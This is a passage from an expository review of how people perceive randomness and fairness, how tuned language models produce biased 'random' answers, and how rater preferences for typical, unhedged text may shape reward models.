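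The students did not think coins were biased. When others ranked four ways of picking the patient at random, 39% ranked the coin fairest, more than chose any other method. Keren and Teigen conclude that people want important decisions to rest on reasons, which a coin toss cannot provide. People accept a coin toss more readily when it protects against a biased decision-maker. In a similar dilemma about a kidney, the coin's average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 when the doctor was related to one of the patients.

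Wording mattered even more. Only 30% of students would "toss a coin" to decide which of two patients got the only intensive care unit, but 67% would "use a random device" and 78% would give both patients an equal chance, which requires a coin or something like it. Raters who reacted this way would train a model to recommend equal chances and avoid mentioning coins.

A person's willingness to use chance also varies from case to case. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, participants decided which of two patients should get a ventilator, or left it to a random draw. They chose the draw for only 20% of the pairs, but 62% of participants chose it at least once.

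### How bad luck makes a fair draw seem rigged

People can judge a coin flip as more or less fair depending on who flips the coin, even though the odds are the same. In the 11 studies of *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* (2025), 5,925 people competed in pairs, with a coin flip deciding the winner. According to the British Psychological Society, some were passers-by in a park who played for snacks. Losers thought the process less fair if their opponent had flipped the coin, and winners thought it less fair if they had flipped it themselves.

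Other experiments hid the role of chance a little better and had similar results. TheScienceBreaker describes an online card game that about 1,000 people played and that took almost no skill. Winners were more likely than losers to call the outcome fair and to credit talent. *I win it's fair, you win it's not* (Kandul and Nikolaychuk, 2023) used a procedure that seemed to depend on participants' actions but was effectively random, and found that people's belief in its legitimacy depended on who had won.

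*People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) is the largest test of how people react to lucky and unlucky streaks. More than 12,000 people predicted five tosses of a fair coin, then estimated how many of the next 20 they would get right. The best estimate is ten, regardless of earlier results, but people's estimates rose by roughly one for each toss they had already guessed correctly. Unlucky participants' estimates were further below ten than lucky participants' were above it.

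This imbalance was larger with a virtual coin than with a real one. After extreme runs of luck, participants were also more inclined to think that something other than chance determined the virtual coin's flips, but not the real coin's. To a user, a language model that reports a coin flip is a virtual coin. If a million people each bet on five fair flips, about 31,000 will lose all five, and some will conclude that the model cheats.

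People also want luck to even out, and this wish need not involve any mistake. Huesch and Brady (2010), in *Allowing repeat winners*, asked 261 people about two raffles among the same ten players, each with a $50 prize. Should the winner of the first raffle be allowed into the second? When they imagined playing, 78% said no, and when they imagined watching, 75% did. The two designs compare as follows for each player:

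| | Winner may enter again | Winner sits out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning nothing | 81% | 80% |
| Chance of winning $50 | 18% | 20% |
| Chance of winning $100 | 1% | 0% |
| Average winnings | $10 | $10 |

Nobody gains or loses on average, but the second design spreads the prizes over more people. Someone can understand the odds and still prefer the second design. A rater who likes coin sequences with frequent changes may have a similar wish for turn-taking, but fairness gives no reason for heads and tails to take turns.

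The same person can also apply different standards before and after a draw. *Unequal chances* cites experiments in which people often chose equal chances beforehand, then switched to equalising outcomes once they knew the results. A rater who compares finished answers always judges after the draw, when the outcome is already known.

### When measures of group fairness conflict

Fairness between groups raises a different problem, because reasonable standards contradict one another. Suppose a test flags people as likely to have a disease, default on a loan or commit a crime. Its precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Its miss rate is the share of true cases it fails to flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of everyone else it flags.

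Suppose the test has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups, which sounds like equal treatment. Half of group A are true cases, compared with a fifth of group B. For 1,000 people in each group, the numbers must be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged (true cases are 80% of these) | 500 | 200 |
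| Flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. The test's designer cannot avoid this by better engineering, short of eliminating errors. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the following identity holds for any such test, where $p$ is the base rate, the share of true cases in the group:

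$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot (1 - \text{miss rate})$$

If precision and miss rate are equal across groups and $p$ is not, the false-positive rates must differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which the designer tries to equalize them. With one threshold for both groups, the false-positive rate is 27% in the first group and 9% in the second. Lowering the threshold for the second group brings both of its error rates close to those of the first, at about 27%. But the identity implies that precision in the second group then falls from 69% to about 54%, so a flag in that group is much less likely to be correct.

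Another popular standard, demographic parity, requires the test to flag the same share of each group. The test above flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails, but a test that never made a mistake would flag exactly the same shares. Nor does demographic parity combine well with equal error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that if a test has the same error rates in both groups, the share of people it gets wrong is at least

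$$\min(p, 1-p)\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{|p_A - p_B|}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the base rate for both groups combined, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the base rates within each group, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the shares of each group that are flagged. Under demographic parity, $\Delta$ is zero. In the example, 35% of all 2,000 people are true cases, so a test that met both standards would be wrong about at least 35% of people, which is the error rate from flagging nobody.

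### What lay people choose

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to find out which standard of fairness ordinary people hold. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Each screen showed ten people of different races and sexes, two algorithms' predictions about them, and what was actually true of each person. Participants saw up to 20 screens and picked the more discriminatory algorithm on each. Software chose the pairs of algorithms to distinguish between four standards. Demographic parity fitted the choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer one. The researchers had expected equal error rates to fit best in the crime scenario and equal accuracy to fit best in the cancer one.

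Demographic parity is also the easiest standard to check on such a screen, because people only have to count predictions and can ignore the true outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues therefore ran a smaller version of the experiment that calculated and displayed all four measures. Demographic parity still fitted the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The two algorithms in each pair were always equally accurate, so nobody had to give up accuracy for parity. In a separate survey that imposed this trade-off, participants gave more weight to accuracy when the stakes were high.

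Later studies that asked differently got different answers. None of the 18 lay participants in *EARN Fairness* (2024) ranked demographic parity first. Seven chose conditional statistical parity, which compares groups only among people who match on relevant features, such as the size of the loan they want. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a study of job matching, participants fell into five clusters. Only one cluster tended to prioritize disparate impact, which, like demographic parity, compares groups' selection rates. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), 26 people without AI expertise assessed a credit-rating system. They picked different measures for different features, set stricter limits than experts usually do, and sometimes preferred to design their own measure.

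Many people prefer accuracy to equality when they have to choose. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans about automated decisions. For prison sentences, mortgages and insurance, participants preferred accurate results with a strong bias towards one group over equal treatment with many errors. One reasoned that "at least the algorithm provides correct [result] to everyone else". However, the favoured group in the survey was brunettes, and participants might have been less willing to accept bias based on race.

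In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants, most of whom knew some machine learning, to rate the fairness of systems for detecting cancer in patients of two races. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no figures for models trained on each race separately. When they learned that those models had different accuracies, for instance 88% and 78%, they tended to rate a final system that kept this gap as fairer than one that reached 88% for both races. That preference is hard to defend on any standard, because the second system is better for one race and no worse for the other. However, the statistical evidence for this comparison was weak.

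People's choices about group fairness depend on what the form displays, so there is no single lay view for a reward model to learn. The preference feedback a developer collects on fairness will partly reflect the standard that the form makes easiest to apply.

### Why a rater of single answers misses unequal treatment

People giving preference feedback usually see none of these measures. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applicants, and the model wrongly calls 20% of reliable applicants in group A risky, but only 5% in group B. Someone judging a single wrong reply can't see that gap. Even someone who knew which applicants were reliable would need about 70 reliable applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test.

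The usual comparison makes this harder because a rater sees two replies to the same request, so both concern the same applicant. A rater can object to a reply that openly mentions race, but not to a pattern spread over thousands of replies that each give plausible reasons.

When people judge a case on its own, they can overlook whether the claims are equal, as one of Keren and Teigen's experiments shows. Students rated how acceptable it was to flip a coin to choose between the man and the woman from the crash, or between two middle-aged women with equal claims. Those who had seen only one case gave the coin about the same rating in both, 3.3 and 3.0 out of 10. Those who had already rated the other case gave it 1.7 for the man and the woman and 5.5 for the two women.

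### The case for giving people what looks random

So far, we have treated a rater who prefers the sequence that looks random as mistaken. Companies that make music players concluded, with good reason, that this preference is not a mistake.

Spotify's *How to shuffle songs?* (2014) explains that the company first used an algorithm that made every order of a playlist equally likely. Users complained that it was not random, because it sometimes played several songs by one artist in a row. But in a fair shuffle of four songs by each of five artists, a song follows another by the same artist about three times on average. Spotify responded by spreading each artist's songs across the list, so that four songs by one band, for example, would land about a quarter of the playlist apart, with some random variation.

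Apple had already received the same complaint. Apple (2005) announced Smart Shuffle, an iTunes feature that let users change the "randomness" of shuffled songs. *shuffle logic* (2006), a blog post, discusses the journalist Steven Levy's suspicion that an iPod favoured the band Steely Dan. It quotes Steve Jobs as saying, "We're making it less random to make it feel more random."

Spotify later went back to a purely random shuffle, and the complaints returned. Spotify's *Shuffle* (2025) describes the current default for paying users. The software draws several random orders, deducts points from each for songs the listener has heard recently, especially if they appear near the start of the order, and plays the order with the best score. Using a reward model to choose among several drafts follows the same procedure.

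Choosing among the orders also changes the odds, even though each order is random. Suppose one song in a list of 20 counts as recent and the software draws four orders. A single random order opens with that song one time in 20, but the chosen order opens with it only if all four do, which happens one time in 160,000.

Designers of strategy games face similar complaints about the chance that an attack succeeds. In a 2010 talk, Sid Meier, who created the *Civilization* series, recalled that testers objected to losing battles at odds of three to one in their favour, and to losing twice in a row at two to one, which should happen one time in nine. Meier's team changed the game to take earlier results into account. Players who examined the code of several *Fire Emblem* games found that the games average two random numbers instead of drawing one, so an attack with a displayed 90% chance hits about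 98% of the time, and one with a displayed 10% chance hits about 2% of the time.

These cases support a serious argument for giving people what looks random. Most people shuffle a playlist for variety and some surprise, rather than to make every order equally likely, and a random order was an easy way to provide both. If spreading out the artists does that better, the listeners who complained were right about the product, even if they used "random" loosely.

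Much the same is true of many requests to language models. Someone who asks for random dinner ideas wants them to differ from one another, and a novelist who needs a run of coin flips for a scene wants one that readers will believe. Raters are more like these users than statisticians are, so their votes are good evidence of what users want. The long runs in truly random sequences may also make the model look broken. On this view, a developer who overrides the raters gives users a worse answer to satisfy a definition of randomness that they didn't have in mind.

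### Where only real randomness will do

The argument for giving people what looks random works for playlists because the listener's enjoyment is the whole purpose, and nobody else depends on the odds. It fails when someone relies on the draw being unpredictable or unbiased.

A company might ask a model each month to pick one of its ten branches for an audit. In a fair draw, the branch just audited has a 10% chance of being picked again the next month. If the model avoids repeats because they look suspicious, that chance is zero, and a dishonest manager there faces no risk of an audit that month. The company's directors might find the model's list of audits more convincingly random than a truly random one, even though it no longer keeps every branch at risk.

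Games between opponents are similar. In matching pennies, the best plan is a mixed strategy, which means choosing each move at random with fixed probabilities so that the opponent cannot anticipate it. If a player follows a model's made-up flips, which switch 60% of the time, the opponent can always bet on a switch, win 60% of rounds and, at a dollar a round, gain 20 cents per round on average.

A lottery can be unfair even if it is drawn only once. If a model that picks "heads" more often than "tails" decides who gets the last place on a course, the person who calls heads has an unfair advantage, and neither person can detect the bias from one result.

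Openness helps in some of these cases. If players agree beforehand that last week's raffle winner must sit out, the raffle is still fair under its new rule. Spotify also keeps a purely random mode for those who want it. But announcing that an audit never repeats a branch only tells more managers when they are safe. And a game that displays 90% when the real chance is 98% may please a single player, but that player also learns to expect too much of a 90% chance.

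It is often unclear from a request which kind of use the person has in mind. "Pick a name from this list" could come from a novelist or from a teacher allocating the only place on a trip. The teacher needs every name to have the same chance, and the novelist would usually be just as happy with an unbiased draw. This gives a model some reason to draw fairly unless the user asks for variety.

### Whether the preference survives an explanation

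One way to separate taste from error is to explain how chance works and see what people still want. If a listener understands that random order produces clusters but still dislikes hearing one band three times in a row, that is a taste a product can serve. An auditor who wants lists without repeats, however, should stop wanting them once they understand this.

Explanations seem to do little on their own. Spotify told users who complained about its shuffle that it was random, but they were still dissatisfied. *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* describes people's suspicion of the person flipping the coin as quick, intuitive and hard to correct. Roberts and colleagues found that participants who knew more about probability were less confident that they could predict coin flips, but their past luck swayed them just as much. *The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological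 Perspective* (Gauvrit and Morsanyi, 2014) discusses a related error, the belief that any process involving chance must give every outcome the same probability. This belief is hard to correct by teaching and even increases with education in probability.

These findings mostly concern what people believe and feel about chance. They do not directly show what people would choose for a given use once they understood how chance works. The raffle study comes closer, because it stated the odds and a large majority still wanted earlier winners to sit out, so that preference seems considered. For playlists, the most useful figure would be the share of listeners who switch to the purely random mode after reading Spotify's explanation, but the company's announcement does not include it.

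## What tuned language models do when asked for random answers

Tuned language models seldom give "heads" and "tails" equal probability when asked to flip a coin, though in principle they could. They put most of the probability on one answer, and when they write out a sequence of flips, they repeat answers less often than chance would produce.

### Single numbers

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They tested the base model, Meta's own tuned version (Llama-Instruct) and three versions tuned with Tulu, an openly published recipe. Each came in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and each gave 1,500 usable answers.

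The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 7. The tuned models gave 7 far more often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers, or more. Every 70-billion-parameter model spread its answers less evenly than its smaller counterpart.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated answer probabilities directly for 18 small open-weight models, rather than estimating them by counting replies. In 28 of the 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, the most likely answer for a number from 1 to 10 was 7. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, Google's Gemma 3 4B put 99.7% of its probability on 17. The median tuned model would have to move 74% of its probability to other numbers to make all 30 equally likely. This figure is the total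 variation distance from a uniform choice, a measure that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap.

The lopsidedness was there before any filtering, so the sampling settings don't seem to be at fault. Temperature flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities before it draws an answer, but Ansari measured these distances at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding a common filter that removes unlikely answers typically changed the distance by only 0.035.

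Forbidding a model's most common answer doesn't help much either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model picked 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of requests.

### Sequences of numbers and coin flips

A model that writes ten numbers in one reply can take its earlier choices into account. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers from 0 to 10, the tuned models used the numbers much more evenly than in single answers. At the larger size, three of the four tuned versions used the numbers more evenly overall than the base model did.

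They did this by hardly ever using a number twice. If each number is drawn independently, a sequence of ten most often contains three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every tuned model most often produced none. Even counts in a single reply are therefore poor evidence of randomness.

Coin flips allow a closer comparison with people. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked six tuned models for one flip and for sequences of 20 flips, then compared the results with those of earlier human experiments. The first row below gives figures at a temperature of 1, and the second gives the typical rate across models.

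| | Fair coin | People | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or only flip is heads | 50% | about 80% | 81% to 100% |
| Outcome changes from one flip to the next | 50% | about 60% | about 70% for most |

When asked for a single coin flip, Llama 3 returned "heads" all 660 times at temperatures up to 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 produced a few tails, but at that temperature many replies from several models were unusable. When asked for sequences of flips, the models almost never produced three heads in a row. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 often alternated between heads and tails.

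Van Koevering and Kleinberg also fitted a statistical model that predicted each flip from the previous seven. For a fair coin, the lowest achievable average squared error is 0.25, which comes from always guessing 50%. People's sequences are nearly as hard to predict, with an error just above 0.24. Most of the language models were more predictable than people, with an error of about 0.15 for Llama 3, so an opponent could exploit their flips more easily. Llama 3.1, at 0.248, was close to a real coin on this measure, but it still began too many sequences with heads. GPT-3.5 differed from the other models by producing occasional long runs and, at low temperatures, too many tails.

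The excess alternation doesn't seem to come only from how models divide text into chunks, called tokens. A model that has a single token for "HT" could alternate more just by using it, but when Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked for flips separated by spaces, which makes every flip its own token, the bias remained. They also blocked Llama 3.1 from using any token that contained several flips, and its alternation rate barely changed. The format still matters a great deal. When Llama 3 wrote its flips without spaces, its alternation rate fell from 65% to 38%, below the 50% expected from a fair coin.

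Another possibility is that the models recite sequences they saw in training. If so, a model given the start of one of its own sequences should finish it the same way. The continuations matched the originals at about half the positions, as expected by chance. Van Koevering and Kleinberg also searched for written-out series of ten or more flips. They found none in a million documents from Wikipedia and a large web collection, and 13 in 115,000 documents from a statistics forum. These searches covered only samples of text, so the continuation test is stronger evidence against recitation. The one exception was Llama 3, which started 97% of its sequences with HTHH, and that looks like a fixed opening.

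Besides coin flips, the same models alternated too much when asked for random bits, steps in a random walk, or the assignment of 20 patients to treatment or control. They alternated most when assigning patients, with Llama 3.1 reaching 80%. This could do harm in a real trial, because a doctor who can guess the next assignment can choose which patient gets it.

### Games and poems

A user could get a list of random numbers from an ordinary random number generator, so West and Potts also tested the models on games where playing well depends partly on being unpredictable. Each model played 500 ten-round games against a program that had access to the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the most likely one.

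In rock-paper-scissors, a random player would win and lose equally often against this opponent. The larger base model lost 49% of rounds and won 34%, for a net score of -15. Llama-Instruct lost 67% and won 17%, for a net score of -50.

The gap was wider in hide-and-seek, where the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched one. The program finds a random hider one time in seven, which gives the hider a net score of +71. The base model scored +51, Llama-Instruct scored -38, and the three Tulu versions scored between -34 and +6. The program found Llama-Instruct in 69% of rounds, almost five times as often as it would find a random hider.

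An ordinary opponent can't see a model's probabilities, so these scores are a worst case. But an opponent could detect some of the same habits by watching the model play. In rock-paper-scissors, every tuned model was more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

The last test was poetry, where the goal is surprise rather than equal chances. West and Potts had the larger base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu version write four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared pairs of poems on originality, pleasantness or overall preference. For each topic, 15 poems competed on each quality:

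| Winning poem came from | Base model | The two tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 topics | 0 topics |
| Pleasantness | 0 topics | 4 topics |
| Overall preference | 1 topic | 3 topics |

A poem's rank for preference correlated modestly with its rank for pleasantness (0.34) and essentially not at all with its rank for originality (-0.08). Four topics are too few to settle much about poetry, but the judges clearly could recognise originality in poems they did not prefer.

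### Newer models

West and Potts tested only models from 2024 or earlier, as did Van Koevering and Kleinberg. Later models are far more capable in most respects, but they have not clearly improved at giving random answers.

The broadest test is *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, June 2026), which has 448 tasks based on 40 probability distributions. Some tasks name the distribution, while others describe a situation, such as an engineer who inspects six parts with given chances of failure and counts how many fail. In others, the model has to give one possible output of a short program that uses random numbers, or shuffle a short list.

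The model answers each task 100 times, with no memory of its earlier answers. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares these answers with 10,000 true draws. For every possible value, the test calculates the share of each set at or below that value, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. A model fails the task if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. With these sample sizes, that means a gap of more than about 22 percentage points.

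This is a lenient standard. On a fair coin, a model that answered "heads" 70 times out of 100 would pass. A true random number generator passes every task. The language models did much worse:

| Model | Tasks passed with 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super (Nvidia) | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% |

GPT-4o, from 2024, and Qwen3.5-2B, a tiny model by current standards, both did better than GPT-5.4, from 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed every shuffling task, even though the test checked only which item came first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have passed 98% of all tasks if the test had used only two answers per task, because two answers fail only when they are wildly implausible. Its individual answers were usually reasonable, but it kept repeating the same few.

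Abaskohi and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning for the main results. Turning it on helped a little, adding one percentage point for Nemotron-3 Super and zero to four points for the three other models they tried. Asking for ten answers at a time helped Nemotron-3 Super much more, raising it from 35% to 52% on the text and code tasks. However, the test pools all the answers and ignores their order, so it would not show whether the model was just avoiding repeats within each list.

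In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) found a similar difference between lists and single answers in 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 in one reply, the median model passed on one distribution and the best passed on six. When each draw was a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed on none, and the other passed on one.

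These scores look worse than UnpredictaBench's partly because the test is stricter. For a weighted coin that should give 1 in 70% of flips, a model fails if its share of 1s is off by about four percentage points. Most failures were much larger. The distances that Zhao and colleagues report for this coin imply that about half the models answered 1 on almost every separate request. Those models gave the most likely outcome, which is a good prediction for one flip but doesn't simulate the coin.

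In the most recent study, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49 on 1 September 2026. Each system got 200 requests in four wordings. There are almost 14 million possible tickets, so the chance of any repeat among 200 random tickets is about one in 700. GPT-5.6 Luna produced only eight different tickets and gave one of them, 7-14-22-31-38-46, 101 times. Claude Sonnet 5 produced 36 different tickets, but its most common one still made up 26% of its answers.

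The lowest number on every system's most common ticket was 7, and Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5 had the same most common ticket. Such a ticket is as likely to win as any other, but the winner may have to share the jackpot with other people who asked the same question. Żatuchin did not check whether any provider had reused stored replies for repeated prompts, which could explain some of the repetition. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Grok 4.5 gave its most common ticket in 8% of replies to a request for "random numbers" and 72% of replies to a request for "lottery numbers".

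All these results concern answers that a model makes up itself. A model that can run code may call a random number generator instead.

### Choosing among options and people

Many everyday requests are for a random choice from a short list, such as a teacher's list of pupils. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept both text and images. They wrote 200 tasks in which no option was better than another, and gave each task to each model 50 times with reasoning switched off.

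They scored the answers with a randomness index, which divides the entropy of a model's choices by the highest possible entropy:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $p_k$ is the share of choices that went to option $k$. The index is 1 when the model picks all options equally often and 0 when it always picks the same one. On English tasks with images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.07, GPT-5.1 scored 0.27 and Grok 4 Fast scored highest at 0.68. The models that people rate most highly in public comparisons tended to score lowest, although seven models are too few to establish a trend.

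Small, irrelevant differences could determine which option a model chose. When Zheng and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 four roses, identical except that one was slightly blurred, it picked the blurred one in 44 of 50 English trials. Models also favoured options in the centre, at the top or on the right. When all four options were blank, most models preferred the one labelled C.

Some tasks asked models to choose at random between people who differed in profession, age or sex. The pattern varied by model, but models consistently chose firefighters, elderly people and young girls more often than chance predicts. This finding comes from only two tasks, and the models' preference for options in certain positions may have contributed to it.

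Zhao and colleagues found larger biases in tasks that specified the target proportions. They asked six models to describe people for an image generator, with the shares of each sex and ethnic group matching the US census. GPT-4o made 75% of the people male, while Llama 4 Scout made 97% female. The target for Hispanic people was 20%, but GPT-4o produced none in 1,000 descriptions. Every model varied people's heights far too little.

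In another task, the models were told to write multiple-choice medical questions and place the correct answer at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, put it at C in 55% of questions and at A in under 5%. A student who knew no medicine could get more than half the questions right by always answering C.

### Which errors resemble human ones

Psychologists have found several of the same habits in people, who also favour 7, alternate too much, avoid long runs and start with heads. The tuned models also tend not to repeat a number, a tendency Wagenaar described in people in 1972. In Ansari's tests, tuned models almost never picked the first or last number in a range, and most of them preferred odd numbers when the range was 1 to 100. Both habits fit Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of why people pick 7.

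Other parts of that explanation do not fit Ansari's results. The models mostly did not avoid the midpoint of a range. They did avoid round numbers, almost completely in the range from 1 to 100, which is not part of Kubovy and Psotka's account. The human data that Ansari cites cover only a few short ranges, so nobody yet knows whether people also tend to pick 42.

Even when people and a model favour the same number, they can choose it at very different rates. When researchers asked 1,770 people for a digit from 0 to 9, 28% said 7. The model that kept picking 42 chose 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10. Because each request starts afresh, asking one model 200 times is comparable to asking 200 people once each. However, a group of people gives varied answers because its members differ, and a single model lacks that source of variety.

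Some models are also more biased than people when asked to flip a coin. About 80% of people start with heads, whereas several older models gave heads every time. Newer models don't all favour heads as people do. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave "heads" in 84% of English trials, but Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each gave "tails" in about two-thirds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave "tails" in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly "heads" in French.

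Word order in a request also affects people and models differently. Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite an experiment in which 87% of people started with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67% did when they mentioned tails first. Alibaba's Qwen started with heads less often when the instructions mentioned heads first (47% of sequences) than when they mentioned tails first (91%).

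## The view that raters' preferences put the bias in

Tuned models share so many habits with people that the people who rated their answers seem the obvious source. On this view, raters favor certain answers for reasons unrelated to quality, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and reinforcement learning then makes them far more common. Researchers have evidence for each step, but it comes from studies of familiar-sounding prose, hedged answers, bulleted lists and flattery, so applying it to coin flips is an inference.

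### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a model that told the same joke all five times it was asked for one about coffee. They blame typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar-sounding text over equally good but less usual text. Psychologists have long known that people like things more when they have seen them before, and that they judge statements to be more truthful when they are easy to read.

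To test for this bias in preference data, Zhang and colleagues measured how familiar an answer sounds by the probability a base model gives its text. A base model is trained to predict a vast amount of writing, so it gives common wording a high probability. To hold quality constant, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer with the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful.

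It did. Their model of the reward is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality. If raters cared only about quality, $\alpha$ would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With the first, an answer that was less typical than its rival by one standard deviation won about 41% of the time, and one that was more typical by the same amount won about 59%. That is a bigger lean than the 55% for "heads" in the earlier example.

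Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though, because some are written more clearly than others. A base model probably assigns a higher probability to clear writing than to clumsy writing, so some of the measured bias may reflect raters' good judgement.

Four other preference datasets give weaker support. Most of them had no separate ratings for correctness, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often the preferred answer was also the more typical one. The share ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, depending on the dataset and the base model. It was lowest, at 52% to 56%, in a dataset of human judgements of summaries, and with 2,500 pairs, chance could produce the bottom of that range. In a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, the share was 58% to 60%, about the same as in one that people had rated, so replacing people with a model does not remove the lean toward typical answers.

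For random answers, the attraction of this theory is that raters need not believe anything false about chance. When many answers are equally good, putting the reward above into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose a base model asked for a number from 1 to 10 picks 7 in 19% of its replies and each other number in 9%. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the tuned model picks 7 in 94% of its replies. With $\lambda$ at 1, it does so in only 26%. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from ordinary written answers, so nobody should read these figures as predictions for single digits. But they resemble the jump in 7s that West and Potts found between the base models and Meta's tuned version.

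The formula can only exaggerate a bias that the base model already has. If all ten numbers start out equally likely, they stay equally likely whatever the exponent. Typicality bias therefore explains the popularity of 7 better than it explains why tuned models avoid repeats, since West and Potts's base models repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance. It also doesn't easily explain the newer models that choose "tails" more often than "heads", unless their base models do too.

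### Raters mark down doubt, and may reward rhyme

Honest answers about chance tend to contain phrases such as "probably" and "about 70%". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters were less likely to choose answers with such phrases. They searched four datasets used to train an open reward model for hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe") and emphatic phrases ("I'm 100% certain"). Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Emphatic texts did slightly worse than plain ones, so the raters disliked doubt but didn't especially like emphatic certainty.

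An answer with no hedge sounds certain even when it isn't emphatic. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on a program's answers to hard trivia questions. About 90% accepted plain answers, and as many accepted emphatic ones, but about 90% chose to look up hedged ones. Training a model not to hedge therefore makes users trust it more, whether or not it is reliable. In the nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, 47% of the emphatic answers were wrong.

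They also compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and a version with only instruction tuning used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained on preference feedback did the reverse. Llama 2's base and tuned models differed in the same way. This fits the theory that raters' preferences cause the bias, although a handful of models from one period is too little evidence to establish it.

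Some people also attribute ChatGPT's habit of writing rhyming poems to raters' preferences. Soon after its release in late 2022, users noticed that it wrote nearly all its poems in rhyming four-line verses, even when they asked it not to. Researchers who asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is famous for free verse, mostly got the same rhyming four-line verses. Even when they included 17 of Whitman's poems as examples, only about a quarter of the results broke the pattern.

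One explanation that circulated online is that most raters didn't read poetry. Anyone who can read English can tell whether two lines rhyme, but few people can confidently say whether free verse is good, so a hurried rater choosing between the two picks the rhyming poem. The reward model then learns to score familiar rhymes highly, and the tuned model learns to stick to them. Supporters pointed out that Anthropic's Claude wrote more varied verse at the time, and that much of Claude's feedback came from a model following written principles instead of from people. But Claude and ChatGPT differed in many other ways, and the argument relies on how the poems look, not on records of what raters chose.

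If the explanation is right, it would also apply to coin flips. Raters would reward the feature that is easiest to check, whether that is a rhyme or the mixed look of HTHHTHTTHT. They can see at a glance that the sequence looks mixed, but judging a source of random numbers takes many samples and some arithmetic.

### How a lean enters the reward model

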